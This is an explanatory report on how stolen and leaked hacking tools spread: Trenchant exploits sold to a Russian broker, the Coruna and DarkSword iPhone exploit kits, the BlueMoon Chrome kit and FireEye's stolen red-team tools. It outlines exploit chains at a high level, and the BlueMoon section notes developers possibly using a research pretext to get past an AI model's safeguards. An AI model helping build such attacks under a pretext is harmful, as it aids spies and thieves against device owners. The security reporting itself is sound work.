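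He pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets. On 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. In May the court ordered him to pay his former employers $10 million, on top of $1.3 million under his plea agreement, Zero Day reported. Prosecutors had asked for $35 million.

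Williams's lawyer argued that the tools were commercial rather than classified, and that Williams had picked those he thought least likely to cause harm. The lawyer also said prosecutors had no evidence that Williams knew or intended that the tools would reach the Russian government. Williams almost certainly knew of the risk, since Operation Zero publicly names that government as a customer. His choice of tools gave little protection because he could not control who used them after the sale. Prosecutors said the tools could have given a buyer access to millions of devices, including some in the United States.

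### Beyond the first buyer

Williams supplied some of the evidence that the tools spread further when he told the FBI that he had recognised "code he wrote and sold" to the Russians in use by a broker in South Korea. He then sold Operation Zero at least one more tool.

This is fairly good evidence of copying. Two companies can write similar exploits for the same flaw, but a programmer is unlikely to mistake someone else's work for his own. The evidence does not show how the South Korean broker got the code. Operation Zero may have sold it to the broker directly or through another dealer. The foreign broker that Trenchant identified in October 2024 may have been the same one, but the published documents do not settle this.

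On the day of the sentencing, the US Treasury made a broader claim in its sanctions announcement, *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network* (2026). It said Operation Zero had sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. It did not identify the user. Sanctions are an administrative measure, so the Treasury did not have to prove the claim in court, but together with Williams's admission, the claim makes resale very likely.

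SecurityWeek's *US Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* reports that the sanctions cover seven people and companies. Among them are the broker's owner, Sergey Zelenyuk; a second company of his in the United Arab Emirates; and another exploit broker that works there and in Uzbekistan. The sanctions freeze any property they have in the United States and generally forbid Americans to do business with them. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that this was also the first time the government had used a law against trade-secret theft that threatens national security.

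One of the seven is Oleg Kucherov, a suspected member of Trickbot, a gang behind ransomware attacks on American hospitals. US officials say he gave Zelenyuk material support, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer*. If they are right, a broker that supplied governments also had contacts among ransomware criminals. There is no public evidence that Trickbot received any of the Trenchant tools.

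A broker has a strong incentive to resell, because it keeps a copy of every exploit it sells. But each new customer makes it more likely that a victim will notice an attack and that the software's maker will issue a patch. So while an exploit is secret, a broker can charge a lot for limiting the number of customers. Once a patch is out or expected, the broker has less to lose by selling to anyone who will pay.

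There are few figures for this second-hand trade. iVerify's *Coruna Executive Summary* estimates that about half a dozen toolkits for taking over iPhones are circulating on the secondary market at any time. iVerify sells protection against such tools, so it has a commercial interest in the threat. Google suspects that Coruna passed through such a market, but this is also an inference, since Google did not see any of the sales.

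### How Coruna breaks into an iPhone

Coruna contains 23 exploits, which make up five full exploit chains. Together they cover every version of iOS from 13.0, released in September 2019, to 17.2.1, released in December 2023. No single iPhone receives all of them. The kit picks the ones that fit the phone, and the attack then runs in this order:

1. A web page loads Coruna's JavaScript in a hidden frame. The script checks that the visitor is using a real iPhone and identifies the model and the iOS version. It stops if the visitor is browsing privately or has turned on Lockdown Mode, an optional Apple setting that disables features attackers often exploit.
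2. One exploit gives the attackers control of the browser's memory. Another bypasses pointer authentication, the signature check on memory addresses that DarkSword's developers also had to defeat.
3. A small program downloads an encrypted list of the remaining components and selects the right ones for the phone's chip and software.
4. On some versions of iOS 16, a further exploit escapes from the browser's sandbox.
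5. A kernel exploit gives the attackers control of the operating system's core. Another defeats the page protection layer, which guards the records that control access to memory, even from someone who has taken over the kernel.
6. A launcher deletes traces of the attack, inserts code into a program that is already running, and starts the implant. It reuses the access that the kernel exploit left open, so the attackers don't have to risk running the exploit again.

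Google lists the exploits by the layer they defeat:

| Layer of protection | Exploits | iOS versions they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Browser memory | 5 | 13 to 17.2.1 |
| Pointer authentication | 5 | 13 to 17.2.1 |
| Browser sandbox | 2 | Parts of 16.0 to 16.6.1 |
| Kernel | 6 | 13 to 17.2.1 |
| Page protection layer | 5 | 13 to 17.4 |

The five browser exploits cover successive ranges of iOS versions without a gap. One works on iOS 15.2 to 15.5, for example, and the next on 15.6 to 16.1.2. Each time Apple blocked one exploit, the developers had another or found one, and they kept the old one in the kit. The old exploits are useful mainly to thieves who attack strangers, some of whom will have phones that are several years out of date.

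Apple fixed the newest of the browser flaws in iOS 17.3, released on 22 January 2024. Google first found the kit in use more than a year later, in February 2025, so the three users it identified were all attacking phones that lacked updates. Somebody had probably used the exploits while they were still zero-days. At least one group did use two of the flaws as zero-days in Operation Triangulation, the spying campaign that Kaspersky exposed in 2023.

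### What each of the three users changed

Google first saw Coruna when a surveillance company's customer used it in highly targeted attacks. Google captured only parts of the exploit chain and named neither the company nor the customer, so the customer may have obtained the kit legitimately.

In the summer of 2025 Google found the same JavaScript on many hacked Ukrainian websites, including those of online shops, local services and industrial equipment suppliers. It attributed these watering holes to UNC6353, the suspected Russian espionage group that also used DarkSword. The group used a new way to reach its victims but apparently left the kit unchanged, with the same framework and exploits. The kit delivered the exploits only to selected iPhone users in one geographical area. Google collected three browser exploits before the server went offline, and then helped Ukraine's national cyber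 response team clean up the sites. It did not describe what the group installed on the phones.

At the end of the year the kit appeared on a very large number of fake Chinese websites, mostly about finance. One imitated the cryptocurrency exchange WEEX and displayed a message urging visitors to come back on an iPhone or iPad. Google calls the group behind these sites UNC6691 and describes it as financially motivated and operating from China. The group did not select victims by location, so anyone who opened one of the sites on a vulnerable iPhone could lose money.

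UNC6691 kept the exploits and added an implant, which Google calls PLASMAGRID, to steal cryptocurrency. It hides inside the iPhone's power management program, which has full system privileges. It searches the user's notes for phrases such as "bank account" and for recovery phrases, which are lists of ordinary words that restore a cryptocurrency wallet on a new device. It can also read QR codes in saved pictures. A thief with a recovery phrase can empty the wallet from anywhere, and no bank can reverse the transfer. The implant can download more modules, most of them written to steal from particular apps. Google lists 18 of these apps, including MetaMask, Phantom and Uniswap.

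Some of the modules' Chinese log messages contain emojis and phrasing that led Google to suspect a large language model had written them. This evidence is only stylistic, and it concerns the implant, not the exploits. Programs that search notes and pictures are much easier to write than iPhone exploits, with or without AI. The group may have used AI to write its own malware, but it got its exploits from someone else.

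If the implant cannot reach its usual servers, it generates a list of fallback addresses from the word "lazarus", which is also researchers' name for the North Korean group behind WannaCry. This could also mislead an investigator, since anyone could have chosen that word. Google did not attribute the attacks to North Korea.

On at least one site, UNC6691 mistakenly used the debug version of the kit, which developers use for testing. Its exploits were readable and still had their internal code names, which is how Google learned that the developers had probably called the kit Coruna. Someone who had only recorded an earlier attack would normally have had just the disguised version. The group more likely received the files from a person with access to a developer's copy, either directly or through several dealers.

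Researchers estimated that the attacks had compromised at least 42,000 devices, according to The CyberWire. That is far fewer than WannaCry's 230,000 computers, but Coruna could not spread from one phone to another, so each victim had to visit one of the attackers' web pages. iVerify described the campaign as the first known mass attack on phones by a criminal group using tools probably built by a state.

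### Who built Coruna?

The link to Operation Triangulation has the best support. Boris Larin, a researcher at Kaspersky, thought the first public evidence was too weak, but changed his mind because the kernel exploits shared source code. Kaspersky also found similar code in other components and concluded that the developers had designed the kit as a whole, rather than assembling it from other people's exploits. These findings are strong evidence that the same developers worked on both, but they do not identify the developers.

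American origin is plausible but less certain. Rocky Cole, a co-founder of iVerify, said Coruna was very likely the work of the US government or a contractor, citing the native English in the code and similarities to tools that others had publicly attributed to the United States. In the same presentation he called American origin "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet", according to Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026). A British or Australian developer could just as well have written the English comments, and Trenchant grew out of two Australian companies.

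Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed Coruna, at least in part. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes the report, which says that both knew the company's iPhone tools. They spoke anonymously because the company had not authorised them to discuss its work. Their account is better evidence than the style of the comments because they had seen the tools, but no published document supports it and outsiders can't check it.

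Their words "at least in part" also leave open who wrote the rest of Coruna. Trenchant may have written some of it without writing the kernel exploits that Kaspersky traced to Triangulation, so the two findings together do not show that Trenchant helped to hack Kaspersky's own staff.

Google's report names no developer or country of origin and does not mention Trenchant or Williams. The three sightings show only when Google noticed each user, so UNC6353 could have had the kit before the surveillance company's customer did.

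### Did Williams sell it?

Nothing public proves that he did. Prosecutors refer to the stolen tools only as Items 1 to 8 and have never said whether they were exploits for iPhones, Android phones, browsers or something else. Trenchant and the intelligence agencies described the tools and the harm in sealed statements, and the judge closed part of the sentencing hearing to the public. Another closed hearing, on Trenchant's losses, was due in May 2026, but the court cancelled it and set the amount without it. The judgment did not reveal what the tools were.

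The evidence linking Williams to Coruna is circumstantial. He stole from the company that reportedly built part of the kit, and he sold to a Russian broker that supplies the Russian government. A suspected Russian espionage group later used the kit. The $2 million contract came soon after the broker raised its prices for phone exploits. Bruce Schneier speculated that a Trenchant employee had sold the kit to the Russian government. The court documents record sales to a broker, not to the government, and do not mention Coruna.

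The dates are consistent with a sale but don't prove one. Williams signed the $2 million contract on 4 December 2023, but Coruna supports iOS 17.2.1, which Apple released later that month. If he sold the kit that day, someone must have updated it afterwards. Williams could have done that under his support agreements, or he could have sold the kit under one of the other contracts instead.

It is also unclear how eight tools would relate to a kit of 23 exploits. The Justice Department describes what he stole as exploit components. Trenchant sold both complete products and separate parts, so one item could have been a whole kit or a single exploit. If he sold only parts, someone else would have had to combine them. That fits poorly with Kaspersky's conclusion that the developers had designed the kit as a whole.

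Coruna could also have leaked without Williams's involvement. Another employee could have copied it, an authorised customer could have lost it, or someone could have broken into a server that held the developers' version. Neither prosecutors nor Trenchant has identified the eight items, so Williams is a plausible but unconfirmed source.

### BlueMoon and the question of a common supplier

In September 2026 several espionage groups were again using the same exploits. Proofpoint's *Once in a BlueMoon* describes an exploit kit for Chrome and Windows that four groups adopted within a week. The first known user was APT31, the Chinese group that had copied the NSA's exploit EpMe. The others have only temporary names so far.

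| First seen in 2026 | Group | Targets | What it installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 August | APT31 | US non-profits, mining companies and commodity traders | A fake Google Gemini browser extension that records keystrokes |
| 2 September | UNK_LateNight | US aerospace companies | ShadowPad, a backdoor |
| 2 September | UNK_DoubleCheck | A manufacturer in Vietnam | A program that downloads further malware |
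| 3 September | UNK_QuietRacket | Governments, consultancies and financial firms in Indonesia and Singapore | Custom malware of unknown purpose |

The attack began with an email containing a link to a page that ran two browser exploits. The developers of BlueMoon had probably built both by studying public fixes. Chrome is based on an open-source project, Chromium, whose programmers published a fix for the first flaw on 7 August, but the update did not reach ordinary users until 3 September. For almost four weeks, anyone who understood the fix could work out the flaw and attack people who had installed every available update.

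The third exploit used a zero-day in the Windows kernel to escape the browser's sandbox. It worked only on older versions of Windows, including Windows 10, which greatly reduced the number of possible victims. Proofpoint saw this limitation as a sign of haste. The exploit dated from 2025, so the developers probably already had it and added it to the new browser exploits.

Some groups removed the kit's comments or disguised its code, and UNK_QuietRacket rewrote the last step to install its malware differently. But the exploits and the code for loading and running them were the same, and Proofpoint concluded that all the versions almost certainly came from one source. eSecurity Planet's *4 Spy Groups Used BlueMoon on Chrome, Windows in One Week* quotes Proofpoint researcher Mark Kelly as saying, "There's no way that this is parallel development".

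Even if the code came from one source, the groups did not necessarily get it from one supplier. Proofpoint suggests a shared commercial supplier, a state-affiliated organisation or a "digital quartermaster" like the one Moran and Koehl proposed after the Hacking Team leak, but one group could also have passed the kit to the others. Proofpoint does not know which of these happened. It suspects that three of the four groups are aligned with China but has not attributed UNK_DoubleCheck to any country, and it has seen other uses of the kit that it cannot attribute. A Chinese state supplier would explain most of what Proofpoint saw, but the evidence does not show that one exists.

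The timing helps to explain why the owners of BlueMoon would share such a valuable tool. They knew that an update was coming, so they lost little by letting several groups use it at once. All four groups set up their servers on the day of their attacks or in the few days before. Proofpoint notes that several Chinese groups had also adopted the same exploits for Microsoft's Exchange and SharePoint shortly before patches were due.

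BlueMoon's developers may have had help from AI. Their code contained long comments on failed attempts and later corrections, and one comment referred to a handover file of the kind AI agents use to pass notes between sessions. Other comments mentioned a Google competition for finding flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The developers may have been working on the competition, or they may have used it as a pretext to get past an AI model's safeguards. Proofpoint considers these signs consistent with AI assistance but not conclusive.

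If AI does make such exploits cheaper to build, groups will have less need to buy or steal them when a fix has been published but has not yet reached users. They would still need another source for flaws the software's maker has not found. Proofpoint expects more spies, and also criminals, to adopt BlueMoon as the updated browsers spread.

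## An iPhone exploit kit copied from a live website and posted publicly

At least three groups had privately obtained DarkSword, the second iPhone exploit kit that the suspected Russian spies of UNC6353 used, by the end of 2025. In March 2026, within a week of the first public reports about the kit, someone posted a copy on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A second Russian group was sending out links to DarkSword by 26 March.

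### Why readable script is easy to copy

DarkSword attacked iPhones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Apple fixed its six vulnerabilities over several updates, which Google Threat Intelligence Group lists:

| What the flaw let attackers do | Zero-day when used? | Fixed in iOS |
|---|---|---|
| Control browser memory (before iOS 18.6) | No | 18.6 |
| Control browser memory (iOS 18.6 and 18.7) | Yes | 18.7.3 and 26.2 |
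| Bypass the signature check on memory addresses | Yes | 26.3 |
| Move from the web page to the graphics component | Yes | 18.7.3 and 26.2 |
| Move from the graphics component to the media service | No | 18.7.2 and 26.1 |
| Control the kernel | No | 18.7.2 and 26.1 |

The developers wrote every stage in JavaScript, which took extra work. For example, once an attack reached the media service, it had to load another copy of Apple's JavaScript engine there to run the kernel exploit. According to Lookout's *Attackers Wielding DarkSword Threaten iOS Users* (2026), the attackers then loaded scripts into several privileged system services, including those that manage passwords and Wi-Fi. Each script gathered the data it could reach, and a final script sent everything to the attackers' server.

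Using JavaScript also made the kit easy to copy. A browser receives JavaScript as text, so a website that attacks visitors with it has to send them the source code. Anyone who saves the files can read and change them in a text editor. Most programs are harder to change because developers compile them before distributing them, which turns the code into machine instructions and removes the comments and most of the names. Anyone who wants to change a compiled program must first work out what those instructions do.

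UNC6353 did not scramble the names in its script or encrypt the script on its way to the phone, steps that would have made the code harder to read. The group left in comments and log messages, and iVerify (2026) also found the original variable names and deployment instructions in English.

### What each user built

Google's report of 18 March 2026 describes three users:

| First seen | User | Targets | Implant |
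|---|---|---|---|
| Early November 2025 | UNC6748, the unidentified group with the Snapchat-themed website | Saudi Arabia | GHOSTKNIFE |
| Late November 2025 | Customers of PARS Defense, a Turkish spyware vendor | Turkey, then Malaysia in January 2026 | GHOSTSABER |
| December 2025 | UNC6353 | Ukraine | GHOSTBLADE |

All three used nearly the same loader, which checks the phone's iOS version and fetches the matching exploit. When UNC6748 added an exploit for iOS 18.6, its loader sent that exploit to every phone, including those that needed the older one. Later in November the group added an exploit for iOS 18.7 and made the same mistake. PARS Defense's and UNC6353's loaders picked the right exploit.

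Google suggests that those two users may have corrected the loader themselves. Alternatively, DarkSword's developers may have sent the updates to UNC6748 first, then fixed the mistakes before supplying the others. In that case, buyers were getting ongoing support, like the updates Peter Williams offered with the tools he stole from Trenchant. UNC6353 may not have received the later updates, since its copy did not support iOS 18.7 even though it was in use after the others.

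PARS Defense put the most work into hiding the kit. It scrambled the loader and some of the exploits, and encrypted the exploits separately for each visitor. In Malaysia, its loader also ran many checks to confirm that the visitor was using a real iPhone and not a researcher's test system. UNC6748 also added code to hinder analysis. It apparently had no exploit for Chrome, so it redirected iPhone users who opened the page in Chrome to Safari.

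Google thinks DarkSword's developers wrote GHOSTBLADE, because its coding style matches the kit's and it depends closely on the kit's shared code. The other two implants use that code differently, which suggests UNC6748 and PARS Defense supplied their own implants. UNC6353 seems to have used the one that came with the kit. GHOSTBLADE copies messages, saved passwords, photos, location history and cryptocurrency wallet data, but does not stay on the phone to monitor the user. Lookout estimates it finishes within minutes and then deletes its files.

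UNC6353 still had to break into websites that Ukrainians visited. Lookout found the group's code on the sites of News of Donbas, an independent news agency, and of an appeals court in Vinnytsia. Stolen data went to a server with a page openly titled "DarkSword File Receiver". The group may have written that page itself or received it with the kit. Lookout judged the group well funded and well connected but technically weaker than its tools suggested. iVerify allowed that the group might have been careless for other reasons, such as not fearing detection or having so many exploits that losing one would matter little.

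### How the copy reached GitHub

Lookout discovered DarkSword while looking for more servers connected with Coruna. Its researchers noticed a web address that resembled one UNC6353 had used before and was registered on the same day. That address led them to the hacked Ukrainian sites, where they captured every stage of the attack, as other people could also have done.

A Proofpoint researcher told The Hacker News (2026) that the copy of the exploit kit on GitHub came directly from one of UNC6353's watering holes. The leaked code supports this. According to *Three lessons from DarkSword* (Pazukhin and Avraham, 2026), it covers iOS 18.4 to 18.6.2 and its deployment code contains comments in Russian, both of which match UNC6353's copy. Some news reports called the leak a new version of the kit, but that may only mean it was new to the public. It is unclear who uploaded it, or why.

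The damage was limited a little because the leaked kit came from UNC6353's copy, which had no exploit for iOS 18.7. It could not break into phones that had installed that update, which came out in September 2025.

### How much skill it took

Justin Albrecht, a researcher at Lookout, told The Hacker News that even unskilled attackers could use the leaked version. Pazukhin and Avraham, who work for Jamf, a company that secures Apple devices, were more cautious and thought the leak made it easier for any skilled developer to replicate the attacks. Both views may be right, since running the kit unchanged takes much less skill than adapting it to a new version of iOS.

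Pazukhin and Avraham counted 156 firmware versions that the kit supported, each with its own memory layout. They estimate that the developers had to buy and maintain hundreds of test devices to support them all. Someone who downloaded the copy got the results of this work for free, and only had to set up a server, change the address where the implant sent stolen data, and get people to open the page.

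The leaked kit, however, succeeded less than half the time in Jamf's tests, whereas spyware companies expect a success rate of at least 90 per cent. The lower rate may be good enough for a thief who attacks thousands of strangers. Pazukhin and Avraham noted that the leaked files were a development version, full of debugging messages, and that a more reliable version may exist.

### TA446 used it in phishing emails

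On 26 March, eight days after the first reports, TA446 sent emails that imitated the Atlantic Council and invited people to a discussion. TA446, an FSB-linked group also known as Callisto, had used Hacking Team's leaked spyware a decade earlier. One recipient was Leonid Volkov, a Russian opposition politician. Proofpoint had never seen the group target Apple devices.

When Proofpoint's automated system followed the link, it received a harmless PDF, probably because the server sent only iPhones to the exploits. *Russia-linked APT TA446 uses DarkSword exploit to target iPhone users* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Proofpoint therefore did not see the kit delivered. Proofpoint's evidence came partly from a DarkSword loader that someone had uploaded to VirusTotal and that pointed to one of TA446's web addresses. The rest came from a public scan of a site the group controlled, which had recorded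 the loader, a browser exploit and the bypass for Apple's signature check.

The scan did not record the exploits that escape the browser's sandbox, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian APT Star Blizzard Adopts DarkSword iOS Exploit Kit*. Without them, the attackers could not have reached most of the data on a phone. The server may have been set to send them only after the earlier exploits had worked, or the group may not have got the whole chain working.

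TA446 sent the emails to governments, think tanks, universities, financial firms and law firms, a much wider range than it usually targets. Proofpoint took this as a sign that the group was trying its new exploit on as many people as it could. The group had been sending far more email than usual for about two weeks, but only the campaign of 26 March is linked to DarkSword. Earlier messages carried a Windows backdoor in password-protected files, so the leak does not explain the whole increase.

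### More than 100 fake sign-in pages

At least seven unrelated operators were running DarkSword by the end of July, according to *What Is DarkSword?* by Censys, a US company that scans the internet. Censys had just identified one operator that ran well over 100 web properties, its term for websites and similar services. Most were on domains that showed visitors a fake sign-in page for Amazon's cloud service.

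Censys compared hashes to show that these sites used the leaked kit. The page that starts the attack was identical on all 27 servers that Censys had labelled as DarkSword on 30 July, and the code still contained Russian comments from the leaked files. This evidence doesn't show who used the kit, but Censys concluded with moderate confidence that the operator spoke Chinese, because the login pages for viewing stolen data were in Chinese.

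In April, Censys had also tried to download the kit's files from 100 web properties. The main implant script and the scripts for stealing saved passwords and iCloud data were the same wherever they appeared, but the loader existed in 14 versions. Operators had evidently changed the parts that deliver the exploits but not the parts that steal data. One copy that Censys published still fetched its loader from the address UNC6353 had used. A domain registrar has since taken that address away from the attackers, so a site with that copy could no longer infect anyone.

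Of the 100 web properties, 49 served none of the known exploit files when Censys checked, so the number of sites overstates the number of working attacks. Those 49 may have been decoys or unfinished, or the exploits may have been temporarily unavailable. The operator replaced its servers quickly. Five of the seven servers hosting one of its login pages on 30 July had not hosted it a week earlier. One short-lived server in Singapore had control panels for both DarkSword and Coruna, so at least one operator probably had both kits.

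### Apple's patches and warnings

Apple had fixed every flaw in the kit before the leak, but many people had not installed the updates. iVerify estimated that up to 270 million devices were running the affected versions, iOS 18.4 to 18.6.2, but did not explain its method in the announcement. Lookout told CyberScoop that about 15 per cent of iOS devices ran iOS 18 or older, while CyberScoop's *DarkSword’s GitHub leak threatens to turn elite iPhone hacking into a tool* puts iOS 18 alone at up to 25 per cent of iPhones. These two figures are harder to use because they include phones with later releases of iOS 18, which already had the fixes.

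Some owners had deliberately stayed on iOS 18. Rocky Cole of iVerify said they disliked the new design of iOS 26 or distrusted its AI features. Apple normally expects people with newer phones to move to the latest major version. On 24 March it released iOS 18.7.7 only for a few older models. On 1 April it extended the update to newer iPhones so their owners could get the latest fixes without switching to iOS 26. The Hacker News (2026) called this an unusual departure for the company. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 18.7.7 and iPadOS 18.7.7* (2026) names DarkSword as the reason.

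MacRumors' *Apple Now Sending Critical Security Alerts to iPhones Running iOS 17* (2026) reported on 27 March that Apple had also begun showing warnings on the lock screens of phones with old software. For people who could not update, Apple's *Update iOS to protect your iPhone from web attacks* recommends Lockdown Mode, which blocked these attacks even on old versions. Safari blocked the known malicious addresses by default, but this gave little protection against an operator who changed addresses every few days.

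### Did publishing the research speed the spread?

The timing suggests that the reports by Google, Lookout and iVerify might have contributed to the leak. DarkSword had been in use for more than four months without a known public leak, and a copy appeared within a week of the reports. Readers of the reports learned that the kit existed, where to look for it and how little its users had done to protect it. Kaspersky had recently collected Coruna in a similar way, from web addresses that Google published.

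But whoever copied DarkSword may have done so before the reports came out. iVerify says it worked with Ukraine's national cyber response team to stop the attacks before publication, and Lookout's dates for one of the servers end on 17 March, the day before the reports came out. If the exploits were already offline at publication, nobody could have used the reports to download them, though the publicity could still have prompted someone to post an existing copy. However, 17 March may only be the date Lookout's researchers last checked the server, which could have stayed online longer.

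The researchers had good reasons to publish. Google had reported the flaws to Apple in late 2025, and patches for all of them were available by 18 March. The kit was already spreading in private, and its victims could not protect themselves from an attack they did not know about. After publication, the US government's cybersecurity agency told federal agencies to patch the flaws, and Apple sent its lock-screen warnings. Lawfare defends researchers who publish vulnerabilities more generally, arguing that security depends on good-faith research reaching software makers before attackers can use the flaws.

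They could have waited until owners of newer phones could install iOS 18.7.7, two weeks later. But Apple might not have extended the update without the publicity and the leak. Vincenzo Iozzo, head of the security company SlashID, told Infosecurity Magazine's *Apple Expands iOS 18 Security Updates Amid DarkSword Threat* that Apple probably did so because the kit was reliable and easy to get. (Jamf's tests cast doubt on its reliability.)

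Posting the exploits is much harder to defend than describing them. People did not need working code to know that they should update their phones. TA446 and the operators that Censys found could hardly have built the attack so quickly from the published reports, so the upload to GitHub probably did far more than the research to spread DarkSword.

### Who made it, and how many phones it infected

Nobody has publicly identified DarkSword's developers. The English instructions and Russian comments suggest they were not the people who attacked Ukraine. References to iOS 17 show the developers had been working on the kit, or an earlier version of it, for some time. The code also mentions a missing function called "startSandworm". Sandworm is the name of the group behind NotPetya, but Google and Jamf think the word was a code name here for another exploit.

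Lookout thought the exploits were probably made for leading spyware vendors, but Pazukhin and Avraham point out that stealing cryptocurrency data fits poorly with police work. If Google is right that the kit's developers wrote GHOSTBLADE, they may have included the code that steals this data. A later owner could instead have added it, and Lookout saw signs that someone had used an AI model to write parts of the implant.

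There is no public count of infected phones. Lookout found evidence that one phone, belonging to an employee at a Ukrainian food manufacturer, may have been infected on 12 February 2026. Proofpoint blocked the emails TA446 sent to its customers, but nobody has said whether TA446's emails infected anyone. Censys could see the operators' servers but not their victims. The real number could be large, because GHOSTBLADE deletes crash reports and its own files, and most iPhone owners have no reason to look for traces of it.

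## What owners can do after their tools are taken

Apple could respond to the DarkSword leak by patching the software that the kit attacked, because Apple makes that software. The owner of a stolen hacking tool usually can't do that, and can't delete the thief's copy either. The owner can warn the maker of the vulnerable software, as the NSA warned Microsoft about EternalBlue. It can also help others recognise the tool, or try to shut down the servers that the tool's new users rely on. FireEye concentrated on helping others recognise its red-team tools after someone stole them in 2020. Fortra, which sells the red-team tool Cobalt Strike, has also tried to shut down the servers of criminals who use pirated copies.

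### What FireEye lost

In late November 2020, an alert at FireEye showed that a second phone had been registered to an employee's account to receive login codes. The employee had not registered it. In *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, Mandia (2021) told the US Congress that more than 100 staff then worked almost around the clock to find out what the intruders had done.

FireEye (2020) announced the theft on 8 December and blamed a state-sponsored group. The stolen tools ranged from short scripts that gather information about a network to frameworks similar to Metasploit. FireEye had already released many of them publicly, and others were public tools its staff had altered to get past basic security software.

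Picus Security's *Tactics, Techniques and Procedures (TTPs) Utilized by FireEye’s Red Team Tools* sorts 60 of the tools by origin. About 43 per cent were publicly available, some slightly modified, and FireEye had developed 40 per cent itself. Picus could not identify the rest. PuppyHound, for example, was a modified version of SharpHound, a free program that maps the accounts and permissions on a Windows network.

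The thieves also got exploits for 16 vulnerabilities dating from 2014 to 2020. None was a zero-day, so an organisation that had installed its updates was protected against these exploits. The NSA's stolen firewall exploits, by contrast, had included one for a Cisco flaw that had no patch yet. *FireEye Hacked* (Schneier, 2020) quotes a news report saying that the NSA's tools were probably more useful than FireEye's, because the US government builds its own, while FireEye based its tools largely on malware it had seen in other people's attacks.

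### Detection rules and a list of patches

FireEye published hundreds of detection rules with its announcement, and Mandia later put the number at more than 500. A detection rule describes a pattern for security software to look for. FireEye wrote the rules in several formats, including YARA for patterns in files and Snort for patterns in network traffic. Defenders could use the rules to search for past break-ins as well as to catch new ones.

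FireEye divided the rules into those that should work with little adjustment and those that each organisation would have to adapt to its own network. It had created the public page for the rules on 3 December, five days before it announced the theft. It also gave the rules to partners and government agencies and built them into its own products.

Patching the 16 listed vulnerabilities gave defenders longer-lasting protection, because a thief can't get around a patch by disguising the exploit. But many of the tools did not need a vulnerability. Some collected passwords from a computer's memory, as NotPetya did, and others misused programs that come with Windows. Defenders had to rely on the rules against those tools.

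### How one rule works, and how a thief can avoid it

One of the rules detects Rubeus, a free tool for attacking Kerberos, the system that Windows networks use to check who is logging in. FireEye's testers also had a modified version, which they called Fluffy.

Rubeus is written for .NET, Microsoft's platform for building programs. When a programmer starts a .NET project, the development software gives it a long identifier, and the finished program normally contains a copy. Security software using the rule reports a match if a file's first two bytes show that it is a Windows program and the file contains the identifier of the public Rubeus project.

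The identifier has no effect on what Rubeus does, so a thief can replace it with another and the program will run as before without triggering the rule. The security researcher John Bambenek points out in SANS Internet Storm Center's *Writing Yara Rules for Fun and Profit* that changing the identifier takes no understanding of the code. Many of FireEye's rules looked for such identifiers or for fixed text, so he expected those rules to stop working soon.

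A rule that matches the working parts of a program lasts longer, because to evade it the thief has to rewrite those parts without breaking them. It also takes more work to write, and may match harmless programs that do similar things. Bambenek suspected that FireEye's analysts were accustomed to writing rules to identify who was behind an attack. Stray text, like the comments in Coruna's code, is useful for that.

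Some of FireEye's simple rules let defenders search for a tool while revealing almost nothing to someone who wanted to imitate it. Picus could not identify about ten of the 60 tools, and the published rule for each of these contained only a project identifier.

### Has anyone used the stolen tools?

CISA's *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020) states that there were no known reports of the stolen tools being misused on the day FireEye announced the theft. In February 2021 Mandia said FireEye had still seen no evidence that any attacker had used them. No confirmed case seems to have become public since.

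The detection rules are more likely to have deterred the thieves from using the tools than to have caught them doing so. FireEye and others were watching for matches, and somebody would probably have reported one. Once the rules were public, anyone with the stolen tools had to alter them to avoid detection, and could get similar tools from the internet with less trouble.

The thieves may also have had little interest in using the tools. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Mandia wrote that they had mainly looked for information about certain government customers. The security researcher Florian Roth thought the most valuable target was FireEye's confidential research on other hacking groups, according to SOC Prime's *FireEye Breach*.

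They had other means of attack. While investigating the break-in, FireEye's staff found a backdoor hidden in updates for Orion, a widely used network management program from the US company SolarWinds. The attackers had used it to get into dozens of organisations. In April 2021 the White House blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service for that campaign. Hackers who could do this gained little from a modified copy of Rubeus. Still, capable groups sometimes use other people's tools. In 2015, for example, APT3 reused Hacking Team's Flash zero-day even though it had its own.

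Somebody may also have used the tools without being noticed. The Rubeus rule matches the public version too, so a match would not have shown that the program came from FireEye. If the thief had changed the identifier, the rule would not have matched. Investigators would have had a better chance of recognising the tools that FireEye wrote itself, but only if the thief left them mostly unchanged.

Lack of interest is the best-supported explanation, though nobody can rule out unnoticed use. It also matters that the thieves never published the tools. Unit 42 said at the time that this made sudden widespread use unlikely. The rules would have been more useful after a public leak, because many people who download a tool change very little of it. Most of the DarkSword operators that Censys examined, for example, had left the data-stealing scripts unchanged.

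### Why criminals pirate Cobalt Strike

Security testers buy Cobalt Strike to control computers they have broken into, but criminals have also misused it widely for a long time. Its implant, Beacon, copies files or installs other programs on the operator's command. One of the tools stolen from FireEye was based on Beacon.

Pirated copies of Cobalt Strike have circulated since the mid-2010s, according to the UK's National Crime Agency. Criminals typically send an email with a link or attachment that installs its Beacon program, then use Beacon to explore the victim's network, steal data and launch ransomware. The agency says this takes little skill or money, partly because criminals can use the free training guides and videos that come with legal copies.

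Fortra vets its customers, but criminals get hold of older versions and "crack" them by disabling the licence checks. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links ransomware spread with cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Attackers also used cracked copies against the government of Costa Rica and Ireland's health service, and hackers working for Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran used them too. Microsoft says attackers with cracked copies tried to infect about 1.5 million devices in two years.

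### Google's rules for outdated versions

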